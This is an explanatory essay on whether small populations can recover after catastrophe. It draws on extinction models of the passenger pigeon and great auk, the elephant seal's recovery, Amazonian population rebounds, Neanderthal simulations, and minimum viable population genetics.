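Stanton then calculated how much each factor contributed to how low the population fell across all the models, and to the chance of it falling to 1,000 females in the 467 models where this happened at least once.

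| Factor | Influence on how low numbers fell | Influence on the chance of falling to 1,000 females |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial hunting | 19.1% | 34.6% |
| Maximum growth rate | 17.9% | 26.5% |
| Failed nestings | 18.1% | 25.0% |
| Natural swings in numbers | 19.0% | 9.8% |
| Generation time | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| Lost forest | 24.5% | 1.2% |

Forest loss did the most to reduce the population but almost nothing to bring it near extinction, because clearing roughly halved the suitable nesting habitat, and a fall from three billion birds to 2,000 takes more than 20 halvings. The models assume that the pigeons could find whatever nuts were left, so they may understate the harm done by breaking up the forest.

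Hunting could explain the collapse only under a narrow set of conditions. The maximum catch had to exceed four million birds a year, which is at the high end of estimates from the time and close to the limit of what traders could ship and sell before the birds spoiled. Yet even ten million birds is only about 0.3% of a population of three billion. A catch of that size could be decisive only if the pigeons were barely replacing their losses. Extinction was most likely in models where the pigeons bred slowly, their numbers fluctuated widely and their nestings often failed. Stanton concludes that commercial hunting could have continued if people had killed fewer pigeons and disrupted breeding less.

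She also asked when the Red List criteria would have classed the pigeon as threatened. By 1855 they would have done so in more than 90% of the runs that ended in extinction, almost always because of the rate of decline. The pigeon would not have met the criteria based on geographic range, because its remaining habitat was still too extensive. However, a listing in 1855 would not have meant that extinction was certain, because the pigeon would also have counted as threatened in about two-thirds of the runs in which it survived.

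### An Allee effect that nobody measured

Hunting and failed nestings can explain how billions of pigeons fell to a few thousand. The usual explanation for why the remaining birds died out is an Allee effect. The biologist Tim Halliday argued in 1980 that the pigeons needed large colonies to breed successfully, so once the colonies had shrunk too far, the species was bound to die out even without more hunting.

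People often repeat this as settled fact. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, a paper on cancer treatment, presents the pigeon as a classic example. It says that hunting and habitat loss alone cannot have wiped out the species, and that small flocks were more exposed to predators and worse at finding food and nesting sites.

Stanton thought an Allee effect was likely, because the birds were highly social and seem to have laid their eggs at about the same time. But she had no data to model one. Partly for this reason, she treated the species as effectively extinct once it fell to 1,000 females. She therefore assumed in her simulations that the last couple of thousand pigeons were doomed, so the results are not evidence that they were. The popular account is inferred from how the pigeons lived, because no one measured how well they bred as their colonies shrank.

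The little direct evidence is ambiguous. Some pairs did nest alone, but there is no record of how many young they raised compared with pairs in large colonies. Captive pigeons often tried to breed but rarely produced healthy young. The lack of a flock might explain this, but so might a poor diet, which is the explanation Stanton considers. Hunters were also ignoring the protection laws, so they may simply have kept killing the birds until too few were left to recover.

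### The great auk and a steady kill

The great auk shows that hunting can drive an abundant colonial bird to extinction even if its small colonies breed as well as its large ones. It was a flightless seabird, probably numbering in the millions, that bred on islands around the North Atlantic. It had to come ashore to lay its single egg, and it did not lay another if someone took it. After Europeans discovered the fishing grounds off Newfoundland in 1497, 300 to 400 ships came every year, and their crews killed auks for meat. In the late 1700s hunters began to spend whole summers on Funk Island, off Newfoundland, killing the birds for their feathers.

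*Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk* (Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2019) examined whether the species was already declining before intensive hunting began. Mitochondrial DNA from 41 birds, up to about 15,000 years old, showed no sign of this. Genetic diversity was high and did not fall over time. The researchers caution that the sample is small and that genetic data would probably miss a rapid decline shortly before extinction. Bones suggest an unexplained decline in the eastern Atlantic over the past 2,000 years, but it was apparently too mild or too local to leave a genetic trace.

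They then simulated 350 years of hunting. In a population of two million, killing 180,000 birds and taking about 26,000 eggs a year never caused extinction, but killing 210,000 birds with the same egg harvest always did. The difference is so sharp because hunters killed a fixed number of birds each year, which was a growing share of a shrinking population, as with the predators and deer described earlier. A population of six million died out in every run when hunters killed 630,000 a year, so tripling the population only tripled the kill needed to wipe it out.

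These simulations left out any other harm from small numbers. They also generously assumed that every mature auk bred successfully every year and that chicks survived even if hunters killed their parents. When Thomas and colleagues used the death rates of the razorbill, the auk's closest living relative, killing just 40,000 birds a year carried a 19% to 33% risk of extinction. But the assumption about hunters was harsh, since crews would probably have caught fewer birds as the auks became scarce.

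It is also uncertain whether crews killed 210,000 auks a year. Thomas and colleagues cite a report of two ships taking about 1,000 auks in half an hour, and point out that 400 ships hunting at that rate for half an hour a year would kill 200,000. Their calculation shows the number was feasible, but it extrapolates from one very successful hunt.

The great auk's growing rarity made museums and private collectors want specimens, so hunters still had a reason to kill it after large catches were no longer possible. In June 1844, on the Icelandic island of Eldey, hunters killed the last reliably recorded breeding pair for a collection.

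### The Rocky Mountain locust between swarms

The disappearance of the Rocky Mountain locust is a reason for caution about Premise 2, though the locust was not a colonial breeder like the pigeon or the auk. In the summer of 1875, a swarm took five days to pass over Plattsmouth, Nebraska. A. L. Child, an observer there, timed the insects' flight, telegraphed nearby towns, and used the results to calculate that the swarm was 1,800 miles long and at least 110 miles wide. That is about 510,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain.

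Estimates of the number of locusts in the swarm differ enormously. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood put it at about 10 billion in High Country News (2003) and compared it with the human population. The introduction to *Days of the Locust* (Serlin and Lockwood, 2007), an interview with him, gives 3.5 trillion. The larger figure fits the swarm's area far better, because 10 billion locusts would be only about one for every 50 square metres, hardly enough to hide the sun. By either estimate, the swarm had at least as many locusts as there are people now. A collector caught the last living specimen on the Canadian prairie in 1902.

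Lockwood argues that the locust's vast range was misleading, because it spread from Canada to Mexico only in outbreak years and retreated between outbreaks to river valleys in Wyoming and Montana. Settlers who farmed those valleys unknowingly destroyed the locust's refuges by ploughing and irrigating the land, grazing cattle along the streams and removing the beavers. Their attempts to kill the swarms with fire, flooding and dynamite had made no difference.

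Lockwood's team recovered 130 largely intact locusts from a glacier in Wyoming. The layers of ice showed that swarms had come and gone for centuries before the settlers arrived, so the species' numbers had fallen steeply before. But Lockwood acknowledges that the glacier revealed little about how the locust died out. He got the idea about the valleys while teaching a class about the monarch butterfly, which ranges across North America in summer but spends the winter in a few patches of Mexican forest.

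Destruction of the valleys is now the accepted explanation, though *The fate of the Rocky Mountain locust, Melanoplus spretus Walsh* notes that researchers have questioned both the cause and whether the species is really extinct. *An analysis of the contrasting fates of locust swarms* attributes the decline to climate instead. Swarms returned to many parts of China in the 1960s despite heavy pesticide use the decade before, and the analysis finds that combinations of temperature and rainfall favoured outbreaks in East Asia but restricted them on the North American plains. This could explain why the swarms stopped, but it explains less well why the locust also disappeared from the valleys where it lived between swarms. In the 1990s Lockwood and his students searched undisturbed valleys near Yellowstone and found none.

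If he is right, the number of places where a species is found in good years can greatly overstate its safety. Premise 2 depends on how many places can support the species in the worst years, and whether one cause could ruin them all.

### The northern elephant seal's recovery

The northern elephant seal is the best evidence that colonial animals can recover from very low numbers. It breeds in crowded colonies on the Pacific coast of North America, where a few dominant males do much of the mating. Commercial sealers hunted it heavily between 1810 and 1860, and by the 1890s people thought it was extinct, but a few had survived on Guadalupe Island, off Mexico.

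The northern elephant seal fell to about 20 animals in 1892, according to Hoelzel, Gkafas and colleagues (2024) in *Genomics of post-bottleneck recovery in the northern elephant seal*. Hoffman, Vendrami and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event*, cite an estimate of 20 to 100 for 1890. The population reached about 350 by 1922, when the species gained legal protection, and about 225,000 by 2010, an average growth rate of 7.6% a year over those 88 years.

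So if the elephant seal has an Allee threshold, it is probably very low. Being all in one place may have helped the survivors. Twenty seals on the same island can easily find mates, whereas 20 pigeons scattered over eastern North America might never meet.

The seals were also lucky. Hoffman and colleagues simulated the crash with different limits on the number of survivors, running each version 100 times.

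| Most seals that could live during the crash | Populations that died out | Lowest number among those that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | none survived |
| 100 | 98% | 7 and 12 |
| 250 | 41% | 23 on average |
| 500 | 0% | 164 on average |
| 1,000 | 0% | 511 on average |

The limits of 100 and 250 match the historical counts best, so the real seals' chance of surviving may have been anywhere from 2% to 59%. The simulated extinctions depended on harmful mutations, which do more damage when relatives interbreed. No population died out in otherwise identical simulations without these mutations. Hoffman and colleagues call the seal's survival "a fortunate outcome". People who use the seal as evidence for Premise 3 can easily overlook this luck, because less lucky species are not around to serve as examples.

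Although the seals recovered in number, Hoelzel and colleagues found that they have only about an eighth of the genetic variation they had before the crash. More inbred females weaned fewer pups a year, although inbreeding accounted for only about 14% of the differences between females in the number weaned. Hoffman and colleagues found no effect of inbreeding on weight, blubber or disease. Hoelzel's team thinks the species may still be more vulnerable to future environmental change than one would expect from its numbers.

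At some point in its decline, the great auk was probably more numerous than the elephant seal at its lowest, but it still died out. Collectors killed elephant seals too, but they stopped, or failed to find the last few, before the species was gone. If they had killed those last few, the population's ability to grow by 7.6% a year would not have saved it. The seal's recovery therefore supports Premise 3 only for a population for which Premise 4 also holds.

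### How far these animals resemble people

People gather in a few places, as the pigeons and auks did, which makes them easier to find and kill. Much of the world's population lives in cities. Rarity usually protects a species from hunters, but it protected the pigeon less because hunters who found a colony could still kill many birds with little effort. The telegraph, trains and ships gave the hunters speed and reach that their prey could not match. An adversary with much better technology than ours might have a similar advantage over human survivors.

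But people can understand what is happening to them, which is probably the most important difference between them and the pigeons. The pigeons went on forming large nestings however many hunters came, while people could scatter, hide, store food or fight back. If people depend on large groups for food, defence and care of their children, though, survivors might have to choose between staying together, which would make them easy to find, and scattering into groups too small to manage.

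Lockwood compares people with the locust more directly. He points out that the locust was mobile and ate at least 50 kinds of plant, whereas people get most of their food from maize, wheat and rice, so being adaptable and mobile is not enough to ensure survival. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because farmers can change crops and people grow food on every inhabited continent. It would be much closer after a catastrophe that left only a few regions fit for farming, such as the nuclear winter that Rodriguez considers, because people would then depend on those regions as the locusts depended on their valleys.

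These animals are also famous because their histories are extreme, so we cannot infer from them how often huge populations collapse. Møller and Laursen (2019), in *The ecological significance of extremely large flocks of birds*, compiled records of 154 bird species that have formed flocks of more than 100,000, and most of them still exist. Møller and Laursen doubt that any other bird depended on the company of its own species as much as the passenger pigeon did.

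The elephant seal is too optimistic a model for human regrowth. The seals grew from 350 to 225,000 in 88 years. At 2% a year, roughly the fastest the world's population has ever grown, 350 people would need about 330 years to reach the same number.

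## Whether small human groups suffer Allee effects

Small human populations can grow faster than the 2% a year in the elephant seal comparison. Many indigenous peoples in Brazil have grown at 3% to 4% a year after losing most of their members. At 3.5%, 350 people would become 225,000 in about 190 years, compared with 330 years at 2%. Premise 3 depends on whether small groups can usually grow this fast, or whether people have fewer surviving children when their group is too small (an Allee effect). Nobody has measured the strength of this effect in people, so the evidence has to come from looking at its possible causes one at a time.

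### Cooperation and growth

People in a larger population can divide up work, trade with more neighbours and copy more inventions. If these benefits are large enough, growth should speed up as a population gets larger, at least until land or food runs short. In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern using radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a stand-in for population, since more people generally leave more remains. They chose eight regions across the six inhabited continents, smoothed the records over 200 years, and picked out periods of uninterrupted growth, which lasted 365 years on average.

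To each period they fitted a formula for growth per 30-year generation:

*R* = *R*ₘ − *cN* − *w*/*N*

Here *N* is the population and *R*ₘ is the highest growth rate it could reach. Competition lowers growth by *cN*, which matters most when there are many people, while the term *w*/*N* represents the lack of cooperation and matters most when there are few. The formula fitted five of six growth periods in the Near East, four of five in North America and every growth period in the other six regions. Growth typically sped up and then slowed as the population rose, among both foragers and farmers.

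The method itself produces some of this pattern. In a smoothed record, the growth rate is close to zero at the start and end of any uninterrupted period of growth, and the population rises throughout. A graph of growth rate against population will therefore tend to show a hump, whatever caused the growth.

The pattern also does not establish a threshold below which people die out, and Lima and colleagues do not report one. With a weak Allee effect, a population of 500 might grow by only 0.2% a year, but it would still double in about 350 years. The formula does make growth negative if *N* is small enough, but Lima and colleagues fitted it only to periods when populations were growing, and counts of radiocarbon dates do not translate directly into numbers of people.

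Their own explanation is that larger populations produce more technology, which feeds more people. They point out that growth also rose with population between 1650 and 1970. The roughly half a billion people alive in 1650 were growing slowly because they lacked later farming methods, medicine and fossil fuels, not because there were too few of them. Survivors of a modern catastrophe would know far more than earlier populations of the same size, so they need not grow as slowly.

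### Peoples who fell to a hundred

*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) provides more direct evidence, from censuses of 238 surviving indigenous societies in Brazil. Contact with outsiders had brought epidemics and violence, and the median low point was 108 people in the 128 societies with suitable counts. Yet about 85% of the surviving societies grew after contact, most of them at 3% to 4% a year. Three apparently recovered from fewer than ten people.

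These societies show little sign of a severe Allee effect at around 100 people. But some of their growth came from immigration and from groups merging. Epidemics that kill mainly the old and the very young also leave an unusually large share of potential parents. Access to medicine might have helped too, although distance from roads and towns made no measurable difference. The largest problem is that the sample includes only societies that survived. About three-quarters of Brazil's known indigenous societies died out after colonisation began, and some may have been too small to recover even after the killing and disease had eased.

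Groups that remain cut off seem to do worse. In *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?*, Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) used satellite images to track the gardens and villages of eight Amazonian groups that avoid outsiders. Seven probably had fewer than 120 people each and showed no sizeable growth over 10 to 14 years. The eighth, with about 400 people in several villages, was expanding.

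A follow-up by Walker, Flinn and colleagues (2023), *Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia*, found that the large group was still spreading and estimated its population at 500 to 1,000. The land it cleared had increased by about 17% a year since 2015. The population cannot have grown that fast, and better access to steel tools may explain much of the difference.

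An Allee effect would explain this, but harm from outsiders is also a good explanation. Miners, loggers and drug traffickers threaten many of these groups, and the small ones may be small because outsiders have killed their members or driven them off their land. With only one large group for comparison, we cannot tell from the satellite images which explanation is right.

### Finding a partner

Hunter-gatherers can find food in small groups. Many spend at least part of the year in bands of fewer than 35 people, because a larger band would soon exhaust the food nearby. But a band of that size usually cannot supply its own marriage partners for long.

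Chance is one reason people in small groups may fail to find a partner. Suppose a band has eight young adults, each equally likely to be a man or a woman, and each can marry only one person of the opposite sex. On average, about 27% of them will have nobody in the band to marry. If ten such bands pool their young adults, the share falls to about 9%. This is a component Allee effect, and it occurs even if all the young people are healthy, fertile and unrelated.

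*Adult Sex Ratios & Partner Scarcity among Hunter-Gatherers* reports that the balance of men and women changed substantially from year to year in two groups of Savannah Pumé in Venezuela, without consistently favouring either sex over 25 years of records. According to *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, an imbalance strongly influenced Pumé decisions to move between groups. Where men are scarce, women may also join existing marriages.

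Incest rules reduce the choice of partners further, since many members of a small band are relatives. White (2017) tested the effect in *A Model-Based Analysis of the Minimum Size of Demographically-Viable Hunter-Gatherer Populations*, using a simulation in which individual people marry, have children and die. A ban on marriage between close relatives raised the minimum viable population by about ten people at most. A much stricter rule assigned everyone at birth to one of eight divisions and allowed marriage only within a division. With monogamy and low death rates, this rule roughly tripled the minimum and cut births from 4.1 to 3.6 per woman. When men could have several wives, births hardly fell.

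People in White's simulation could marry anyone eligible in the population, however far away. In an earlier simulation that White describes, the archaeologist Martin Wobst placed bands of 25 people on a honeycomb grid and had each young man search the nearest bands first. The area a man searched before finding a wife typically held between 79 and 332 people, depending on the conditions.

How far survivors would have to travel to find each other depends on population density. If 800,000 survivors were spread evenly over the world's land, a circle containing 79 of them would have a radius of about 70 kilometres, and a circle containing 332 would have a radius of about 140 kilometres. A healthy adult could walk that far in a few days, but would have to know which way to go.

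### Whether survivors would look for one another

Rodriguez estimated how hard it would be for groups of survivors to find each other after a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people. If the 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire, an English county, to find another. Groups of 100 would have to cross an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. The calculation, which she calls naive, assumes survivors are spread evenly and leaves out mountains and oceans.

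If bands of ten were evenly spaced, each would have about 1,860 square kilometres to itself and be some 43 kilometres from its neighbours. A band that walked 20 kilometres a day and noticed anyone within 2 kilometres of its path would search 80 square kilometres a day, and should meet another band after about 23 days on average. If people lived in groups of 100 instead, there would be a tenth as many groups, and a meeting would take about eight months.

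Real survivors could do better than walk at random. Rodriguez expects them to meet at water sources, along roads and in cities where they scavenge. They could light fires on high ground, and some might get radios working. She thinks it extremely likely that at least some groups would join up within a generation.

Her estimate assumes that people are trying to find one another. If they hid instead, and a searcher could notice them only from within 200 metres, each search would take ten times as long, or about eight months of continuous walking for bands of ten and more than six years for groups of 100. People who were found might also run away or fight.

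One of Rodriguez's main uncertainties is whether groups of survivors would avoid each other. She thinks some probably would for months or years, out of fear of disease or violence, but that the advantages of living in larger groups would outweigh this fear within decades at most. The pathogen might die out, and with fewer people there would be less reason to fight over supplies.

In the Amazon, fear has lasted longer than that. The last man of one people in south-western Amazonia lived alone for at least 35 years until his death in 2022. Walker, Kesler and Hill report that people interviewed after contact agreed that they had stayed isolated mostly because they feared extermination and slavery, although they had wanted to trade, especially for steel tools. About 40 Txapanawa, who had probably fled drug traffickers in Peru, did approach outsiders in Brazil in 2014. Early reports mentioned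 respiratory infections, though the Brazilian government said nobody had died.

But these groups were avoiding a far more powerful society that had killed many of their relatives. Scattered survivors would have less reason to fear one another once the catastrophe was over. Avoidance would also cause extinction only if nearly every small group kept it up, since a few successful mergers could repopulate the land. That is unlikely after a single shock, but much more plausible if a pathogen is still spreading or an attacker is still looking for large groups, because hiding would then be sensible for each group even if it left all of them too small to sustain themselves.

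### Did Neanderthals die out because they were few?

Neanderthals are the closest human relatives whose extinction researchers have modelled in detail. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, around the time modern humans were spreading through Europe. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues asked whether small numbers alone could explain the extinction. They gave the modelled Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers to avoid assuming that Neanderthals were inferior.

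They simulated populations that began with 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 individuals, running each version ten times for up to 10,000 years per run. At the levels of inbreeding damage researchers have estimated for modern humans, inbreeding put only the populations of 50 at risk. Since Neanderthals probably numbered at least 5,000, the team thinks inbreeding alone is unlikely to have caused the Neanderthals' extinction, even if they lived in a hundred isolated bands.

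An Allee effect was much more dangerous. Without one, a third of the women gave birth each year, or one birth per woman every three years. In small populations the share fell according to this formula:

share giving birth = 33% × *N* / (*N* + *h*)

*h* is the population size at which the share is half of normal. Of the ten populations that began with 1,000 individuals, at least one died out when *h* was 200, and all ten did when it was 301. In a population of 1,000, an *h* of 301 lengthens the average gap between births from three years to four. Hunter-gatherers' average gaps range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so Vaesen and colleagues conclude that a realistic Allee effect could have been enough to cause extinction.

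That conclusion is premature because nothing shows that small numbers cause the four-year gaps between births common among hunter-gatherers. If *h* were 301 for people, women in a population of 108 would give birth only once every 11 years, and the Brazilian societies could not have rebounded from that size as they did. The model also produced extinction in a population of 70,000 when the gap reached 3.84 years. For small numbers to cause a gap that long in a population of 70,000, *h* would have to be almost 20,000, and a population of 20,000 would then have only about half the normal number of births. This is hard to believe of people who live and marry among a few hundred others.

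The simulated populations died out so easily because they grew by only about 0.8% a year to begin with. Any lasting cause that cut births by a quarter would have destroyed them, whether or not it was related to population size. The margin is similarly narrow in a rival model, *Living on the edge* (2019), where a fall of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children wipes out the Neanderthals within 2,000 years.

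However, the simulations by Vaesen and colleagues did not include bad years that affect everyone, or the possibility that more children die when there are fewer adults to hunt and look after them.

Another difficulty is that small population size does not explain why Neanderthals vanished when they did, since genetic evidence suggests that their populations had been small for more than 300,000 years. The team answers that a small population can survive for a long time by luck, and that modern humans may have settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) also gives isolation as a possible cause, because the land suitable for Neanderthals did not shrink while their population was falling. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, from the same year, Neanderthals disappear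 by interbreeding with repeated small waves of modern humans.

The total Neanderthal population is uncertain, with estimates cited in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) ranging from 5,000 to 150,000. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt surveyed 216 researchers for *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (2021) and found the prevailing view was that demography was the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance. But demography covers much more than Allee effects, and the survey measured researchers' opinions, which may be wrong.

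### Skills that need many learners

A small population might also lose knowledge. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argued that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas separated it from mainland Australia. Over about 8,000 years, its people seem to have stopped making bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears, boomerangs and other equipment.

Henrich's explanation is that people try to copy the most skilled person they know, and usually do it slightly worse. Occasionally someone copies unusually well or stumbles on an improvement, and the next generation copies that person instead. A larger population has more such lucky learners. In the model, average skill changes each generation by

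−*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of people who can learn from one another, *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, and *β* is how much copies vary. Harder skills have a larger *α*. If *α* is five times *β*, more than about 83 people can maintain and improve the skill. If it is nine times *β*, it takes about 4,550. A population of 1,000 would get better at the first skill while gradually losing the second.

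Some evidence suggests that small groups have more trouble maintaining skills and tools. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they could make a simple arrowhead or a complicated fishing net. Larger groups were more likely to keep both skills. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies and found that those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Ten societies is a small sample, but islands suit this kind of comparison because their populations are fairly separate.

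Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distance increased over successive rounds only when each person saw one predecessor's planes. Seeing more planes may have overloaded people's memory. The paper also cites an analysis of hunter-gatherer societies that found no support for a link between population and technology.

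The archaeology is also disputed. According to a review that the same paper cites, Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on making more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. The other side of the debate lists clothing among the losses.

*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* summarises two objections to Henrich's model: some small populations maintain very complex technology, and population size has a much weaker effect under more realistic assumptions. Henrich answered the first critic, Dwight Read, in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006). *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* tested the assumptions at issue, which concern how skill varies between learners and how reliably they choose the best person to copy. Henrich's result largely held when these were relaxed, though with some qualifications.

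Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, the case does not show that losing skills leads to extinction. Tasmanians survived for thousands of years with whatever tools they had, until Europeans arrived. Any losses were also slow. A population of 1,000 growing by 1% a year would reach about 20,000 in 300 years, so it could become too large to keep losing skills long before it lost as much as Tasmania may have.

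A more urgent danger is that a group may lack the knowledge it needs from the start. Rodriguez retells some of Henrich's examples of stranded explorers, including the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 members died in the Arctic while local Inuit lived there successfully. In Australia, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in an area where local people knew how to prepare nardoo, a plant that slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 if it is prepared wrongly. Their companion John King survived with the help of the Yandruwandha people. Someone who could teach the explorers local skills might have helped them, though a larger party would not have.

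### What people can do about it

Of these handicaps, researchers have clearly observed only the shortage of partners in small bands of people, and the Pumé dealt with it by moving. Nobody has shown that this shortage, or any other effect of small numbers, creates a threshold below which a whole human population declines. The severe effects appear in models whose key quantities no one has measured. The Brazilian recoveries suggest that any threshold is low for people who have neighbours, but they are weak evidence about groups that have none.

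Unlike most animals, people can also change the conditions that produce an Allee effect. They can relax marriage rules, though relaxing them too far would make inbreeding the greater danger. They can arrange marriages between distant groups, raise orphans together, and send a young person to learn from the only good blacksmith within a week's walk. Books can preserve instructions after the last expert has died, though a reader may need years of practice to follow them.

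Except for books and marriage rules, all of these remedies require groups to meet, which would be much harder if the danger continued.

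## How few people can sustain a population

Even if a catastrophe ends and its survivors can find one another, Premise 3 holds only if there are enough of them. Writers on human extinction often put the minimum at 100 to 1,000 people, while conservation biologists often want several thousand animals before they consider a species safe. The two groups are mostly considering different dangers and lengths of time, so their figures conflict less than they seem to.

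### What the minimum depends on

The minimum viable population (MVP) is the smallest population with a stated chance of persisting for a stated time. The ecologist Mark Shaffer introduced the idea in 1981, requiring a 99% chance of surviving for 1,000 years despite chance variation in births and deaths, bad years, genetic damage and natural catastrophes. *Minimum viable populations* (Flather, Hayward and colleagues, 2011) recounts that Shaffer chose both figures "tentatively and arbitrarily". Later researchers have mostly used a 95% chance of lasting 50 to 100 years.

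If the risk is the same every year, a 95% chance of surviving a century allows an extinction risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year, while Shaffer's standard allows only about 1 in 100,000. Populations facing those risks would last an average of about 2,000 and 100,000 years, respectively. Lande's formula, which accounts for good and bad years, gives the number of people the land must be able to support for a population to last that long on average. The table assumes that the population grows by an average of 1% a year when there is room.

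| Standard deviation of yearly growth | People needed to last 2,000 years on average | People needed to last 100,000 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 14 | 510 |
| 12 percentage points | 54 | about 200,000 |

Under the stricter standard, a small increase in the variability of population growth multiplies the minimum population by almost 400, and nobody could predict that variability precisely enough after a catastrophe. The figure of 14 is also too low, because a few unlucky births and deaths could wipe out 14 people, a danger that Lande's formula for bad years leaves out.

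Ecologists usually estimate a minimum viable population (MVP) by simulation. They measure a population's birth and death rates and how much these vary, put them into a model along with any other dangers they think important, and run it many times at each starting size. The MVP is the smallest starting size at which enough of the runs end with survivors.

Many quoted figures are genetic minimums, which cover only inbreeding and the loss of genetic variation. An all-causes minimum also covers famine, disease, accidents and bad weather, so it can't be lower than the genetic minimum for the same standard of safety. After a collapse, a failed harvest could kill a small group within months, whereas inbreeding causes harm over generations. A group large enough to avoid genetic problems may therefore still be much too small to be safe.

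### The 50/500 rule

The best-known genetic minimum is the 50/500 rule. In 1980, the geneticist Ian Franklin and the biologist Michael Soulé proposed that an effective population size of 50 would prevent serious harm from inbreeding in the short term. Franklin added that 500 would preserve a population's ability to evolve indefinitely.

Inbreeding is harmful because most people carry damaging mutations that have little effect as long as their other copy of the gene works. Relatives tend to carry the same mutations, so their children are more likely to inherit two faulty copies. In a small population, everyone eventually becomes related.

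A simple formula describes how fast this happens. A population of effective size *N*ₑ has 2*N*ₑ copies of each gene. The chance that two copies in the next generation both descend from the same one is 1/(2*N*ₑ), and variation shrinks by that share. After *t* generations, the share of the original variation that remains is:

(1 − 1/(2*N*ₑ))^*t*

The table shows how much genetic variation a closed population would lose without new mutations. Variation here means the chance that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ.

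| Effective size | Lost after 1 generation | Lost after 10 generations | Lost after 40 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 87% |
| 50 | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2% |

Even a population that stayed at an effective size of 50 for ten generations, or about 250 to 300 years, would keep about 90% of its genetic variation.

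*Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a 2025 study of chimpanzees, explains that the figure of 50 corresponds to a rise in inbreeding of 1% per generation. There was little evidence that this rate is tolerable. According to *Genetics in conservation management* (Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook, 2014), Franklin and Soulé relied on the opinion of animal breeders and on limited data from domestic and laboratory animals, which live in easier conditions than wild ones. Franklin and Soulé were considering only about five generations.

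Frankham and colleagues recalculated the harm from inbreeding using data from wild animals. Five generations at an effective size of 50 would reduce fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing, by an average of 26%. They consider a loss of 10% tolerable. Their calculation requires an effective size of 142 to stay within that limit, but they recommend at least 100 because the data are limited and because of purging, in which natural selection removes harmful mutations as inbreeding exposes them. Researchers disagree about how much purging helps, and *On the consequences of ignoring purging on genetic recommendations* (2015) examines what happens when such rules leave it out.

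People may suffer less from inbreeding than these wild animals. In a population with an effective size of 50, the average person would be as inbred as a child of first cousins after six or seven generations. In 2010 Alan Bittles and Michael Black estimated that such children are about 3.5 percentage points more likely than others to die before or during childhood. Their estimate leaves out any effect on fertility, and survivors without medicine might fare worse. But it is consistent with the Neanderthal simulations, in which inbreeding alone endangered only the smallest populations.

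The figure of 500 is the *N*ₑ at which mutation adds genetic variation to a trait as fast as chance removes it. Chance removes 1/(2*N*ₑ) of the variation each generation, which is one-thousandth when *N*ₑ is 500, and the calculation assumes that mutation adds the same fraction back.

Frankham and colleagues argue for at least 1,000, double Franklin's 500, because his calculation applies to traits that have little influence on survival or reproduction. Much of the variation in fitness itself consists of mildly harmful mutations that might be useful if the environment changed. These mutations are rare, so they are easily lost by chance. Frankham and colleagues describe their answer as preliminary, since geneticists have not agreed on a figure. When Franklin and others defended the old rule, Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014) replied that the doubling was conservative. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes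 in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a 2025 study of otters, notes that some researchers still think 50 and 500 are enough.

This dispute matters less for human survival than it may seem. Flather and colleagues point out that 50 and 500 are targets for preserving genetic diversity and have little direct connection with the risk of extinction. A population with an effective size of 250 falls short of both long-term targets but would lose only about 2% of its genetic variation in ten generations. If it were growing, it would pass 500 long before the loss became serious.

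### From effective size to a head count

A population usually needs more than 50 people to have an effective size of 50, mainly because some adults have many more children than others (Waples 2024, *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*). In a population of constant size, the effective size divided by the number of adults is approximately 2/(1 + *φ*), where *φ* is the variance in the number of children per adult divided by the average. If chance alone decides who has children, *φ* is about 1 and the two sizes are about equal. If the variance is four times the average, the effective size is about 40% of the number of adults.

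An imbalance between the sexes also lowers the effective size, but only an extreme imbalance lowers it much. With *N*ₘ men and *N*_f women, the effective size is 4*N*ₘ*N*_f/(*N*ₘ + *N*_f). This gives 84 for a group of 30 men and 70 women, and 36 for a group of 10 men and 90 women.

Frankham and colleagues assume that the effective size is between a tenth and a fifth of the head count when they lack better information. An effective size of 50 would require 250 to 500 individuals, and an effective size of 1,000 would require 5,000 to 10,000. Some of the Red List's limits for threatened species, 250 and 2,500 mature individuals, come from similar arithmetic.

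For people, these ratios may be too low. Waples shows that some very low ratios come from combining two kinds of average over several generations. In one of his examples, the effective size is 40% of the head count in every generation, but the faulty method gives 11%. At 40%, 125 adults would be enough for an effective size of 50. The ratio among survivors would depend on how evenly they had children. A group in which a few powerful men fathered most of the next generation would need to be much larger than a group of ordinary couples.

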